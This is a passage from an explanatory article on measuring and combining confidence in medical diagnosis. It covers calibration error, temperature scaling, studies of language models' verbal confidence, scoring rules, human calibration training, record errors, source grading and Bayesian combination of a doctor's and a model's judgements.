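Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and 60% for another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075

The error of 0.075 combines two groups of answers, one with no measured error and one in which the model is wrong two and a half times as often as its stated confidence implies. A doctor who acts only on the confident answers would be relying on the second group, where the error is larger than 0.075.

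The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 75 answers in each group had been right. With separate bins the ECE would be 0.15, because the model is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. A single bin covering both would have an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75%, for an ECE of zero. Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but contain fewer answers, so chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 20 answers at 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.09. It therefore helps to know how many answers and bins were used to calculate a published ECE.

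### Correcting confidence with a temperature

If a model is overconfident in a regular way, a simple correction can help. Temperature scaling divides the model's log-score ℓ for each option by a single positive number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k/T) / sum over j of exp(ℓ_j/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The analyst picks the temperature that gives the best calibration on a set of marked answers, then applies it to new questions.

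Suppose the 200 answers above came from questions with two options. At 90% confidence, the odds in favour of the chosen option are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%, which matches that group's accuracy. The same temperature lowers the other group's confidence from 60% to 55%, although 60% already matched its accuracy, so the ECE falls only from 0.075 to 0.025. No other temperature gives a lower ECE for these answers, because any temperature that lowers the first group's confidence also lowers the second's.

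Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the model's preferred answer to each question doesn't change. With two options, the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same, and the AUROC in this example is 0.59 before and after scaling. With three or more options, questions with similar confidence can swap places, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options. Temperature scaling can therefore bring the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it cannot make that confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

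Estienne and colleagues applied a slightly more flexible correction to the image classifier VGG19 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The correction reduced the ECE from 0.197 to 0.044. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.867 to 0.857, and the error rate stayed at about 26%.

A temperature is fitted to the average relation between confidence and accuracy in a set of cases, so it can fail when the cases change. Suppose that when the clinic's model gives a confidence of 90%, it is right on 80% of photographs from the clinic's camera and 60% of phone photographs. If three-quarters of the photographs come from the camera, overall accuracy is 75%, and the clinic will correct 90% to 75%. If phone photographs later make up three-quarters of the total, accuracy at the same confidence falls to 65%, and the corrected figure is ten points too high even though the model has not changed.

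The best temperature for a model can differ between benchmarks. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a best temperature for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, of 7.8 on one benchmark and 4.5 on another. On a two-option question, the higher temperature would reduce a raw probability of 99.9% to 71%, and the lower one would reduce it to 82%. Part of the difference in temperature may come from the benchmarks' formats, since one offered four options per question and the other ten. A clinic that borrowed a temperature from a published benchmark would not know which correction suited its own patients. It would need its own marked cases, and new ones after any change of camera, patients or model.

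### What verbal confidence predicts

When users cannot see a model's token probabilities or activations, verbal confidence is the easiest signal for them to get, so it matters what that confidence measures. In June 2026, Kumaran tested what it measures with a two-stage experiment adapted from rodent studies, in which an animal makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

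In the first stage, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence in the answer. Neither request mentioned that a further decision would follow. In the second stage, the model saw the question and its earlier answer again and decided whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well each confidence signal predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would commit to it.

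Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 answered questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that Kumaran converted to multiple choice with four options, and from the science questions in MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each. The models gave their verbal confidence both as a number and as one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kumaran compared these ratings with temperature-scaled token probabilities.

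Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC for correctness was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, 0.53 to 0.65 for labelled verbal confidence and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. On MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of the numbers Gemma 4 gave were 100, which made them useless for ranking. The table gives the SimpleQA results for labelled confidence and token probabilities.

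| Model | Verbal: is it right? | Verbal: will the model commit? | Tokens: is it right? | Tokens: will the model commit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In every row, verbal confidence predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts correctness. Across both benchmarks, the median difference was 0.13 for labelled confidence and about 0.02 for token probabilities. However, for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token probabilities also predicted the decision better than correctness, by 0.10 or more.

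Kumaran then tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode. The benchmarks now included difficult questions from SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Verbal confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

But token probabilities lost their advantage, and verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for verbal confidence and 0.54 for token probabilities. After a model has reasoned to an answer, the probability of the final letter is often close to 1, even if doubts came up during the reasoning. On two of the benchmarks, Kumaran tried to get around this by cutting the reasoning off 95% of the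 way through and asking for the current answer, but regards the result as only a partial measure of the model's uncertainty. The rule that token probabilities are more trustworthy than a model's own report therefore applies to these non-reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, and may not hold for a reasoning model in a clinic.

### Other explanations for the gap

Verbal confidence could predict a model's decision to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it only estimated correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster states 80% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the rest, and answers only at 70% or above. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because one in five of the 80% answers is wrong and three in five of the 60% answers would be right. The gap between the two AUROCs is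 0.38, even though the confidence estimates have no fault.

Kumaran anticipated this objection and removed from each verbal rating the part that token probabilities could predict. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. In the eight non-reasoning combinations, the remainder of the labelled ratings still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities the part that verbal ratings could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit.

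That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The rating and the decision may both draw on the same internal estimate. If that estimate is too low, the model will rate its answer low and also abstain, so the "noise" will predict the decision. A shared error would therefore explain the result as well as a distinct readiness to commit would. The difference matters little to someone who uses the rating, because in the non-reasoning models, the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities did not explain did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

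Some of the similarity between the models' verbal ratings and their decisions may also come from timing. The models produced both while reviewing an earlier answer, whereas the token probabilities came from the moment of answering. The Is True method reads a token probability during a review, so it could help separate the effect of reviewing from the effect of how confidence is measured, but Kumaran did not include it.

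Other explanations for the gap between how well ratings predict decisions and how well they predict correctness look less promising. The standard second-stage prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. A neutral version cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gap remained. Controlling for the difficulty of each question changed little. Coarse ratings can't easily explain the gap either, because having only ten labels limits both predictions.

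Evidence from models' internal activations supports a link between confidence and commitment. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered, before it saw the second-stage prompt. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. The model's tendency to commit was therefore largely in place as soon as it had answered.

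Kumaran also altered activations during the second stage, but only in Gemma 4. The model abstained more often when Kumaran pushed its activations in a direction associated with low verbal confidence, after removing what that direction shared with token probabilities. A direction specific to token probabilities also changed the abstention rate, so the decision to abstain does not depend on verbal confidence alone.

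Asking a model whether it stands by its answer therefore adds less reassurance than it seems to. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure of a diagnosis and then says it would tell the patient, both answers probably reflect the same internal state, so the doctor would need other evidence for a second opinion.

### What is known about the newest models

For several of the newest models, the available results concern abstention, not stated probabilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but ranked only 15th on non-hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. The model also led the benchmark's overall index, which balances the two measures.

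A model can do well on recall but badly at declining questions it can't answer correctly. In an invented test of 100 questions, a cautious model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines 30, while a bolder model gets 66 right and 20 wrong and declines 14. The bolder model has more right answers, but it declines only 41% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, compared with 75% for the cautious model. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the cautious model scores 50 and the bolder model 46.

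Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model, describes a similar trade-off. On factual questions without reference material, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, so a newer model is not necessarily a safer source.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the November system card that calls Claude Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The criticism came from an exercise in which expert teams used the model for scientific work, and it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing research. This is a criticism of the model's scientific judgement, and a model with this fault could still give accurate probabilities for factual questions.

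None of these findings can be converted into an expected calibration error (ECE), which requires a stated confidence for every answer. Estienne and colleagues published ECEs in May 2026, but for smaller or older models. On trivia questions, the ECE of verbal confidence was 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.16 for Ministral 3 8B and 0.20 for Qwen3.5 9B. Kumaran's June 2026 figures for labelled confidence on SimpleQA ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 4. ECE varies so much between models and question sets that these results give little basis for guessing what it would be for a newer model in a clinic.

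### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Separate scores for answers and confidence can favor different systems, since one system may give fewer wrong answers while another is better at flagging its own. Estienne and colleagues add that AUROC and ECE are not comparable between systems that give different answers, because each system's confidence is judged on a different set of mistakes. Flagging mistakes is easier for a model that makes only obvious ones.

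A common remedy, which goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, is to assign a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer, 0 for accepting a right one, and γ for rejecting an answer, for example because a doctor then has to do the work. A user who believes the stated confidence c should accept the answer whenever 1 − c ≤ γ.

If γ is 0.2, the user in the calibration example accepts answers at 80% confidence or more. Of the 200 answers, the user accepts the 100 at 90%, of which 25 are wrong, and rejects the 100 at 60%. The average loss is (25 + 100 × 0.2)/200 = 0.225. Rejecting every answer would give an average loss of 0.2, so the user would be better off without the model. If the clinic corrects the 90% to 75%, the user rejects both groups and the average loss falls to 0.2, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

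The right value of γ depends on the user, and a developer may not know it. Estienne and colleagues therefore average the cost over all possible values of γ, with a setting n that controls how much weight each value gets. They call the result ECUAS, for expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems. For n = 0 and a large number of possible answers, the cost of one answer is

cost = u + w × ln(1/u)

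where u is 1 − c, and w is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A right answer at 90% costs 0.10. A wrong one costs 1.32 at 60%, 2.40 at 90% and 4.62 at 99%, so confident mistakes are expensive.

ECUAS is a proper scoring rule, so a system minimises its expected score by stating the true probability. If 75% of a group of answers are right, their average score is u + 0.25 × ln(1/u), which is lowest when u is 0.25. For the 200 answers, treated as open-ended, lowering the stated 90% to 75% reduces the score from 0.72 to 0.68, while the error rate stays at 32.5%.

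The area under the risk-coverage curve, an older and widely used alternative, would not show this improvement. It measures how the error rate changes as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident, so it depends only on the order of the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Estienne and colleagues found almost the same area for token probabilities (0.025) and verbal confidence (0.024), but the ECUAS scores for n = 0 were 0.27 and 0.46 (lower is better on both measures). The table gives these scores for all four models on 455 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

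| Model | Probability of the whole answer | Is True | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The probability of the whole answer is best for three of the four models, and Is True is best for the fourth. This order depends on n. At n = 128, the score is close to a plain error rate, and verbal confidence is best for all four models because asking for it happened to produce slightly fewer wrong answers. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, as it usually would in medicine.

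These scores are only as reliable as the answer key. Estienne and colleagues marked the 455 questions by hand after finding that automatic marking was often wrong and that its errors greatly affected the ranking of systems. Clinics have a similar problem because only biopsied lesions have a confirmed diagnosis, and doctors do not choose which lesions to biopsy at random.

ECUAS also assumes a user who takes the stated probability at face value and tries to minimise cost. A clinic that instead tunes its cutoff on its own past cases needs only a good ranking, so the older measure may be enough. The simple version used here also counts every wrong answer equally. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the clinic would have to put that weighting into the formula before using it to choose a model.

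## Estimating the reliability of people and data sources

A doctor's stated probability needs the same checks as a model's. But a doctor gives far fewer estimates than a model does, and may become more or less confident after seeing the model's confidence. Patient records raise a different problem because they rarely indicate how likely an entry is to be wrong.

### Asking a person for a probability

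A question used to estimate a doctor's reliability should name an event that somebody can check later, such as "Will the biopsy find cancer?" An answer to "How worried are you?" can't be scored, even if it is honest. It also helps to ask before the doctor sees the model's estimate, since otherwise the answer will partly reflect that estimate.

Many people find it hard to express how sure they are as a number. A common aid is the equivalent bet test, which compares their confidence with a gamble whose odds are known. Suppose a doctor says there is a 70% chance that a biopsy will find cancer. An interviewer offers the doctor two imaginary bets with the same prize. One pays out if the biopsy finds cancer, and the other if the doctor draws a red ball from a bag in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. A doctor who prefers the bag thinks the chance of cancer is below 70%, and should lower the figure,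 and the number of red balls with it, until the two bets seem equally good.

The usual score for such estimates is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a doctor who gives a lesion a 70% chance of being malignant scores 0.09 if it is malignant and 0.49 if it is benign. Like ECUAS, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so doctors get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If three in ten lesions of some type are malignant, a doctor who says 30% each time will average 0.21, while one who says 10% or 50% will average 0.25.

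Brier scores from different groups of patients are not comparable. Among the 1,000 lesions of which 100 were malignant, the forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without examining any patients. A good specialist who sees only difficult referrals, half of them malignant, might score 0.15. Even on the same patients, useful skill can improve the score only slightly. The forecaster who sorts those 1,000 lesions into a 30% group and a 5% group scores 0.08.

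### What feedback and training achieve

Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are often cited as unusually well calibrated, and all of them soon learn whether they were right. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, review two ways of supplying such feedback artificially. Outcome feedback gives people the correct answers and a total score. Performance feedback compares how often people were right with how often their confidence implied they would be, for example by telling a doctor that 14 of the 20 lesions they rated 90% likely to be malignant were malignant. Several studies found that performance feedback improves calibration. The evidence on outcome feedback is more mixed, and in some studies such feedback turned overconfidence into underconfidence or encouraged hindsight bias.

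Kelly and Mandel then tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and combines both kinds of feedback with the equivalent bet test and a "premortem", in which people assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger, and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

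Calibration improved overall but worsened on one of the two tasks. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not make them better at sensing when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group. It also cannot show how long the change lasts, because half the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course.

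Shorter training has also improved forecasts. In a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that forecasters who took a module of less than an hour had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those in the control condition. An improvement of that size would reduce a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of training on the app modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores.

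A course that lowers everyone's confidence is wrong for people who are already too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of one unit's work and found good discrimination and calibration. The remaining errors were mostly underconfidence. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, much of this bias disappears when the forecasts are made more extreme afterwards. The correction resembles temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For example, if events that an analyst rates at 70% happen 84% of the time, squaring the odds turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, which is 84%. The analyst doesn't have to change, but the clinic or agency needs enough of that person's past forecasts to know which way to adjust new ones.

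### A doctor's confusion matrix

Many doctors record a diagnosis without a probability. Their past cases can still show how reliable their diagnoses are. The usual tool is a confusion matrix, a table that compares what a person said with what turned out to be true. Suppose the clinic has biopsy results for 100 lesions that one doctor had already judged by eye.

| Biopsy result | Doctor said malignant | Doctor said benign | Total |
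|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 12 | 68 | 80 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities. The doctor says "malignant" for 80% of malignant lesions and 15% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the hypothesis that a lesion is malignant, the ratio is 0.80/0.15, or 5.3, when the doctor says "malignant", and 0.20/0.85, or 0.24, when the doctor says "benign".

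Only 20 of the hundred cases were malignant, so both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the doctor's 80% detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, and the one for the ratio of 5.3 runs from about 3 to 9. If there had been only five malignant cases and the doctor had caught four, the estimate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from 38% to 96%. If the doctor had caught all five, the estimate would be 100%, and software that used this figure unadjusted would treat the doctor's "benign" as proof that a case was benign. Adding one imaginary case to each cell, as in the counting rule for the two 50% models, prevents this by changing five successes out of five to six out of seven, or 86%.

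Estimating a doctor's reliability takes more past cases when there are more possible diagnoses. For ten diagnoses, a matrix showing how often the doctor gives each diagnosis for each true disease has 100 cells and 90 probabilities to estimate. Five hundred past cases would supply an average of five per cell, and almost none for rare diseases. A sensible compromise is to start with the average matrix for all the clinic's doctors and adjust it as one doctor's cases accumulate, though this will make an unusually good or bad doctor look ordinary for a while.

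The choice of which lesions to biopsy can distort the matrix even when there are plenty of cases. Suppose the clinic biopsies every lesion that this doctor calls malignant but only a quarter of those the doctor calls benign. The matrix would then show 16 caught cancers and one missed one, so the doctor would appear to catch 94%. It would also show 12 false alarms and 17 correct dismissals, for an apparent false-alarm rate of 41%. The clinic can correct both rates by counting each lesion in the biopsied quarter four times, but only if it chose that quarter at random rather than letting doctors pick the lesions that worried them.

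### Models that accept an uncertain answer

A concept-based model for medical diagnosis first predicts features that people can recognise, such as fluid in the lungs, and then uses them to predict a diagnosis. A radiologist who disagrees about the fluid can correct that feature, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. Designers had usually assumed that the person making the correction is certain and right. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the person is unsure, for example when the radiologist enters a probability of 0.7 that fluid is present instead of 1.

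They began with simulated doubt in two datasets. In UMNIST, which they built from images of handwritten digits, the model adds up several digits, and the features are the digits themselves. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the model uses 13 findings to predict whether the scan is clear. Models trained only on labels without any doubt benefited much less from corrections when the corrections contained even a little doubt. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss, including when training and testing involved different amounts of doubt, but too much doubt in training did harm.

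Collins and colleagues then turned to doubts that people had actually expressed. In CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, labellers described 28 groups of features and marked each group "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to turn "probably" into a number for the software, and their choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide which alternatives the doubt covered. Someone who is only "probably" sure that a beak is dagger-shaped may be torn between dagger-shaped and pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every shape made corrections considerably less useful.

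Averaging the labels of everyone who had seen a given species gave markedly better results than using individual labels. However, this comparison overstates the benefit of averaging. The model is trying to predict the species, and a person looking at an unidentified bird could not supply the average for its species.

To get finer judgements, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to describe two birds each by dragging bars to show how probable each feature was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 judgements. Most participants were reasonably calibrated, partly because they correctly gave rare colours such as purple a probability of zero, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. The answer key used species averages, so some apparent errors may reflect real doubt about a bird whose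 back or tail was out of view.

CUB-S was hard for the models, even those trained on the older "probably" labels. Some uncertain corrections turned a wrong identification into a right one, and others did the reverse. If the clinic lets the doctor enter 70%, it therefore also needs to train the model on uncertain entries and check how often this doctor's past 70% entries were correct. The participants were paid online workers looking at birds, so the size of the problem among dermatologists is unknown.

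### How a model's confidence affects a person's

A doctor's track record from before the clinic bought its software may no longer show how reliable the doctor is a year later. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Without help, the participants were right about 64% of the time.

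In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's 80.4%, and it remained closer in the last stage, without the AI, than it had been at the start. The effect did not differ significantly between participants who were advised by the AI, those who had an equal say with it and those who watched it make the decision. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, and that group's confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first.

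Participants' confidence changed but their accuracy did not, so their calibration changed. A participant who is right 64% of the time and moves from 72% to 78% confidence goes from eight points overconfident to 14. Someone equally accurate who moves from 90% to 82% becomes better calibrated. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most participants. At the start, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages that relation was too weak to detect.

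Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment lacks a group that only practised for 120 questions. Some of the rise in participants' confidence could be due to familiarity with the task. Li and colleagues point out that people who started out more confident than the AI tended to become less confident, which practice would not obviously explain. However, extreme scores often move toward the average on a second measurement. An experiment with several AIs that differed only in their stated confidence would show how much of the change was due to the AI's confidence.

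Generative AI can distort people's judgment of their own performance even when it doesn't state its confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their performance by about four. In the first study of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence tracked accuracy less well among people who had asked for AI advice. In the second study, exposure to the advice had no such effect. The problem may therefore come from the decision to ask, or from the kind of person who asks. Each participant completed only four tasks, which is very few for measuring an individual's calibration.

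A clinic can take some fairly simple steps to help keep its doctors' estimates reliable. It can record a doctor's estimate before showing the model's, tell doctors how their past estimates turned out, and set aside some cases for doctors to assess without the model. The clinic can use those cases to check whether doctors' 70% estimates still prove right as often as they used to.

### What can be wrong with a record

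Data sources go wrong in different ways, which need different checks. The simplest is measurement error. If single readings of the size of the spot on the patient's shoulder typically vary by 1 mm, the average of four independent readings will typically vary by 0.5 mm. But if the camera software always adds 1 mm, the average of four hundred readings will still be 1 mm too high, and only a comparison with a ruler will reveal the error.

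Missing and outdated entries are harder to spot. An empty "previous cancers" field may mean that the patient had none, that nobody asked, or that the answer is in another hospital's files. A "none" entered in 2019 may have been correct then but be out of date now. Software that stores all of these as "no" discards the information a doctor needs to tell them apart.

Data can be biased by what was collected even if every entry is accurate. Suppose half of all earlier melanomas are missing from the clinic's records, but whenever a biopsy finds cancer, staff search the old files and recover most of the missing ones. The records will then show a history of melanoma far more often in patients with malignant lesions, partly because staff searched their files more thoroughly. Staff have not yet done that search for a new patient, so a ratio calculated from the old files will be too high.

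Finally, the origin of an entry may be doubtful. "Previous melanoma" could come from a pathology report, the patient's memory of a mole removed in the 1990s, or the file of another patient with the same surname. Copying makes this worse, because the entry looks the same after three transfers as it did originally.

### How errors weaken an earlier melanoma as evidence

The record in the clinic case lists an earlier melanoma. Assume that this is true of 15% of patients whose new lesion is malignant and 5% of those whose lesion is benign. With perfect records, the entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.05 = 3. Now suppose that the record is wrong for 10% of patients in either direction, so that one in ten real melanomas is missing and one in ten patients without a melanoma has an entry for one. Then

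Pr(entry | malignant) = 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22

Pr(entry | benign) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

and the ratio falls to 0.22/0.14, or about 1.6. An error rate of 10% has removed most of the evidence.

False entries cause nearly all of the drop in the ratio. If one real melanoma in ten were missing and every entry were genuine, the probabilities would be 0.135 and 0.045, and the ratio would still be 3. If no melanomas were missing but one in ten of the other patients had a false entry, the probabilities would be 0.235 and 0.145, and the ratio would again be 1.6. Most patients have never had a melanoma, so even a low rate of false entries among them produces many false entries relative to genuine ones. It is therefore well worth phoning the other hospital to ask for its pathology report, since a confirmed entry has a ratio of 3.

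The phrase "10% of entries are wrong" can also mislead. In the calculation, it means that 10% of patients without a melanoma have a false entry. If one lesion in ten at the clinic is malignant, about 64% of the melanoma entries are then false. If an auditor instead finds that 10% of the melanoma entries are false, the database is much better, and the ratio is about 2.7. Software that used the auditor's 10% in the formula above would discard good evidence.

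The doctor learns little from an absent entry. Its likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, with perfect records and 0.78/0.86, or 0.91, with the faulty ones. How any of these ratios should change the model's 30% depends partly on what information was already used to produce it.

### Grading the source apart from the claim

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code to label doubtful information, and NATO still uses a revised form of it. An officer grades the source's reliability with a letter and the claim's credibility with a number.

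| Source | Reliability | Claim | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgement, so they are not the worst grades. They are much like an opinion in subjective logic with an uncertainty of 1. Sources and information are graded separately because good sources sometimes pass on bad information. If an excellent pathology laboratory reports a melanoma, but the patient has no scar and remembers no operation, the report might be graded A4. The likely explanation is a mix-up between patients, which a single grade of "fairly good" would hide.

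Officers have trouble rating a source's reliability separately from a claim's credibility. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that they mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Some matching is expected, since reliable sources tend to report true things. But Miron, Patten and Halpin found in 1978 that people may use the source's reliability as a clue to the claim's credibility. If they do, anyone who gives weight to both grades counts the source's reputation twice.

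People also interpret the codes inconsistently. In 1975 Samet showed US Army captains pairs of reports with different codes and asked them which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the captain's choice or were equal for both codes, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least once.

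Experiments also differ on whether people give more weight to credibility or reliability. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) cites experiments in which officers gave credibility more weight, contrary to doctrine, and proposes a formal procedure that starts from credibility and then adjusts it for the source. Samet's captains also gave credibility more weight. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found no such difference in 2023 when they asked analysts how accurate a piece of information was. The procedure may still be good, but not all the experiments support its premise.

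Rating sources separately from their claims seems worth copying in a clinic, but using letter grades seems less so. "43 of the last 50 entries we checked from this hospital were correct" means the same as a B, and software can calculate with it.

### Retrieved documents that disagree or miss the question

Many language models now answer using retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Suppose a search of a patient's files returns a 2019 questionnaire that says "no previous cancers", a 2022 letter that reports a melanoma, and two later summaries that repeat the letter. Counting these documents as three against one could mislead. The summaries add no evidence if they were copied from the letter, and the questionnaire may not conflict with it, because the melanoma could date from 2021.

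The software can extract from each passage the claim, the person it concerns, the date it applies to and where it originated. It can then merge copies and check whether the remaining claims could all be true. Only the contradictions that remain are evidence that a source is wrong. If the letter gave 2015 as the date of the melanoma, the questionnaire and the letter could not both be right. The system should then show the doctor both claims with their dates and origins, because a fluent summary that adopted one without mentioning the other would be worse than no summary.

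Retrieval can also return passages that are on topic but do not contain the answer. Search software usually ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so a leaflet on melanoma may score highly for "Has this patient had melanoma?" without mentioning the patient. The correct result is "not stated", which the system must be able to record separately from "no".

Sometimes, though, finding nothing in a source is informative, and how informative depends on what the source would normally contain. Of 1,000 patients at the clinic, about 60 have had a melanoma. A regional pathology archive that holds 95% of diagnosed melanomas would have no melanoma record for three of those 60, or for the other 940 patients. If a search of the archive finds nothing, the chance that a patient has had a melanoma falls from 6% to 0.3%. Referral letters that mention an old melanoma only one time in ten would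 omit it for 54 of the 60. A search of the letters that found nothing would show the same "no results" on the screen, but the chance would fall only to 5.4%.

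## Combining a person's judgement, a model's output and recorded data

For the patient with the spot on one shoulder, the clinic has a model's estimate of 30%, a doctor's diagnosis and a database entry for an earlier melanoma. Bayes' rule can combine these into a single probability of cancer. The calculation is short, but it requires estimates of how reliable each source is and how much the sources repeat the same information, and this repetition causes most of the difficulty.

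### Multiplying the evidence

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, derived a rule for a common situation in which the model gives a probability for every possible answer and the person gives only an answer. Let y be the true answer, h the person's answer and m the model's probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

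p(y | h, m) ∝ p(h | y, m) × p(y | m)

where ∝ means that the products still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The second factor is the model's probability for y, after a correction such as temperature scaling. The first is the chance that the person would give this answer if y were true and the model had produced these probabilities. Estimating it directly would take a separate track record for every output the model might produce.

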